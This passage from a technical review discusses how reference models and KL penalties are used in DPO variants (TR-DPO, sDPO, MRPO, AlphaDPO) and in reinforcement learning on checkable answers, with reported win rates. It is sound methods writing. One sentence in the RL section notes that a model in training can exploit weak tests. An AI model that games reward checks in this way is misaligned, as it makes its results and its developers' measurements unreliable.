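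The best β was 1 with a well-matched reference, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 when the starting model was the reference. A larger β pulls the policy more strongly towards its reference, which makes sense when the policy should move in that direction. The best Mistral policy came very close to its reference's win rate but did not exceed it, so much of the gain may be imitation of the reference.

Using a different reference also means that the pairs don't all start with a margin of zero, as they do in standard DPO. The policy and the reference disagree before training, so some pairs start with large positive or negative margins for reasons unrelated to the labels.

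### References that move during training

A developer can also update the reference as the policy improves. Fu and Xue (2026) describe several ways to do this in *TPMM-DPO*. TR-DPO either gradually blends the policy's weights into the reference or replaces the reference with the current policy at intervals. sDPO splits the dataset into parts and uses the policy trained on one part as the reference for the next. Iterative DPO also uses the policy from one round as the reference for the next, but trains on newly generated responses in each round.

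Each time the current policy replaces the reference model, all log-ratios reset to zero, and the penalty no longer includes how far the policy had already moved. If the reward stays the same, the optimum after the first round is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β), and after the second to π_ref × exp(2r/β). Three rounds with β = 0.1, each trained to its optimum, therefore produce the same policy as one round with β ≈ 0.033. Repeated replacement loosens the constraint in stages and increases the effect of any error in the reward.

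Fu and Xue tested this on Llama-3.2-3B by swapping the labels of some pairs at random. Their own method builds each new reference by averaging the weights of the policies from all rounds so far. It learns how much each policy should count by testing how well the merged model separates chosen from rejected responses. These are win rates over the supervised fine-tuned model, in percent:

| Reference for the next round | Swapped labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
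|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest policy | none | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| Latest policy | 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| Latest policy | 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| Merged policies | none | 58.2 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Merged policies | 10% | 56.8 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| Merged policies | 30% | 53.0 | 57.4 | 58.9 |

With clean labels, using the latest policy as the reference worked in every round. With 10% of the labels swapped, the third round undid part of the gain, as we would expect if errors accumulate. But merging also helped by 6.9 points with clean labels, so resistance to noise cannot fully explain its benefit. A simple average of the policies reached 63.7% with 10% noise, and a DPO loss that corrects for the rate of wrong labels reached 65.9%. Much of the benefit is therefore available without merging models.

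### Several references at once

Multi-Reference Preference Optimization (MRPO) penalises the policy's average KL divergence from several models. Its loss is the DPO loss with one combined reference, a weighted harmonic mean of the models' probabilities. This mean stays close to the smallest probability. If two equally weighted models assign probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001 to a response, the combined value is about 0.002, so a response is probable under the combined reference only if no model gives it a very low probability. A simpler variant, MDPO, computes a separate DPO loss for each reference and averages the losses.

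Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) compared these approaches in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with seven reference models of up to 14 billion parameters, using length-normalised losses and 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets. They also devised four new ways to weight the references.

On SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, DPO with a single reference beat every combination of references for six of the seven possible choices of that single reference. On UltraFeedback, one combination did slightly better than all the single references, but the margins of error overlapped. The original MRPO and MDPO weightings failed on UltraFeedback within five batches because of numerical errors, which its longer responses may have caused.

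Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the choice of reference matters little, because the reference mainly keeps the text coherent while the preference pairs supply nearly all of the useful signal. This seems to contradict the four-point gain that Liu and colleagues got from a stronger reference. However, Wu and Echarghaoui used a very small policy and measured only how often it gave the chosen response a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, which is a poor measure of how well a model writes. Their experiment is a good reason to doubt that using several references is worth the extra effort, but it is weaker evidence that all single references are equally good.

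### Mixing the reference with the policy

AlphaDPO keeps SimPO's score and uses the reference model to set a different target for each pair. Its loss is

−log σ(SimPO score difference − [γ + α × M*]),

where M* is the pair's DPO margin, rescaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one over the training data. The program treats the bracket as a constant when it computes the gradient. A pair that the policy has already separated by more than average gets a higher target, so it keeps more of its weight. Setting α to zero gives SimPO.

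Wu and colleagues found that AlphaDPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than SimPO in all four settings they tested, by 1.0 to 3.1 points. Sun (2026) compared the methods again in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* and found no consistent advantage for AlphaDPO. It scored 74.9% to SimPO's 73.1% on Gemma-2-9B, but 41.5% to SimPO's 44.0% on Llama-3-8B.

Differences of this size are hard to interpret, because the same method's score can differ by more than this between papers. For the same Mistral chat model, DPO's win rate was 26.8% in the SimPO paper and 20.3% in the AlphaDPO paper.

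Sun also proposes using the reference model to generate one response per prompt, always taking the most probable token. If the policy still assigns a higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one, the loss adds a penalty that makes the generated response less probable. This raised the win rate to 46.4% on Llama-3-8B and 78.2% on Gemma-2-9B. The outputs were also longer than those of DPO, SimPO and AlphaDPO, and Sun has not yet tested whether penalising acceptable responses harms other abilities.

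### Current practice

Most openly documented recipes have kept the reference model for training on preference pairs. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both used length-normalised DPO with a frozen reference. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 (2025) used Anchored Preference Optimization, a DPO variant that also scores responses by log-ratios. SimPO remains a common baseline in research. Sun reports that several other DPO variants gave no consistent gains over it and were often more sensitive to their settings.

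Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has moved further away from using a reference model. DAPO, a 2025 recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage also omits the penalty.

The penalty is also less necessary here than in RLHF. Unlike a learned reward model, a program that compares a final answer with the known solution stays accurate when the reasoning before the answer looks unusual, although the model being trained can still exploit weak tests. The unstable runs of Çağatan and Akgün, by contrast, used a learned reward model. Omitting the penalty saves the memory and computation that a reference model needs.

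Even recipes that keep the KL penalty often make it very small. With β = 0.001, a solution whose log-probability is 100 nats higher under the policy than under the reference loses only 0.1 points of reward, while a correct answer usually earns 1 point. DeepSeek-R1 kept a penalty of this size but replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps.
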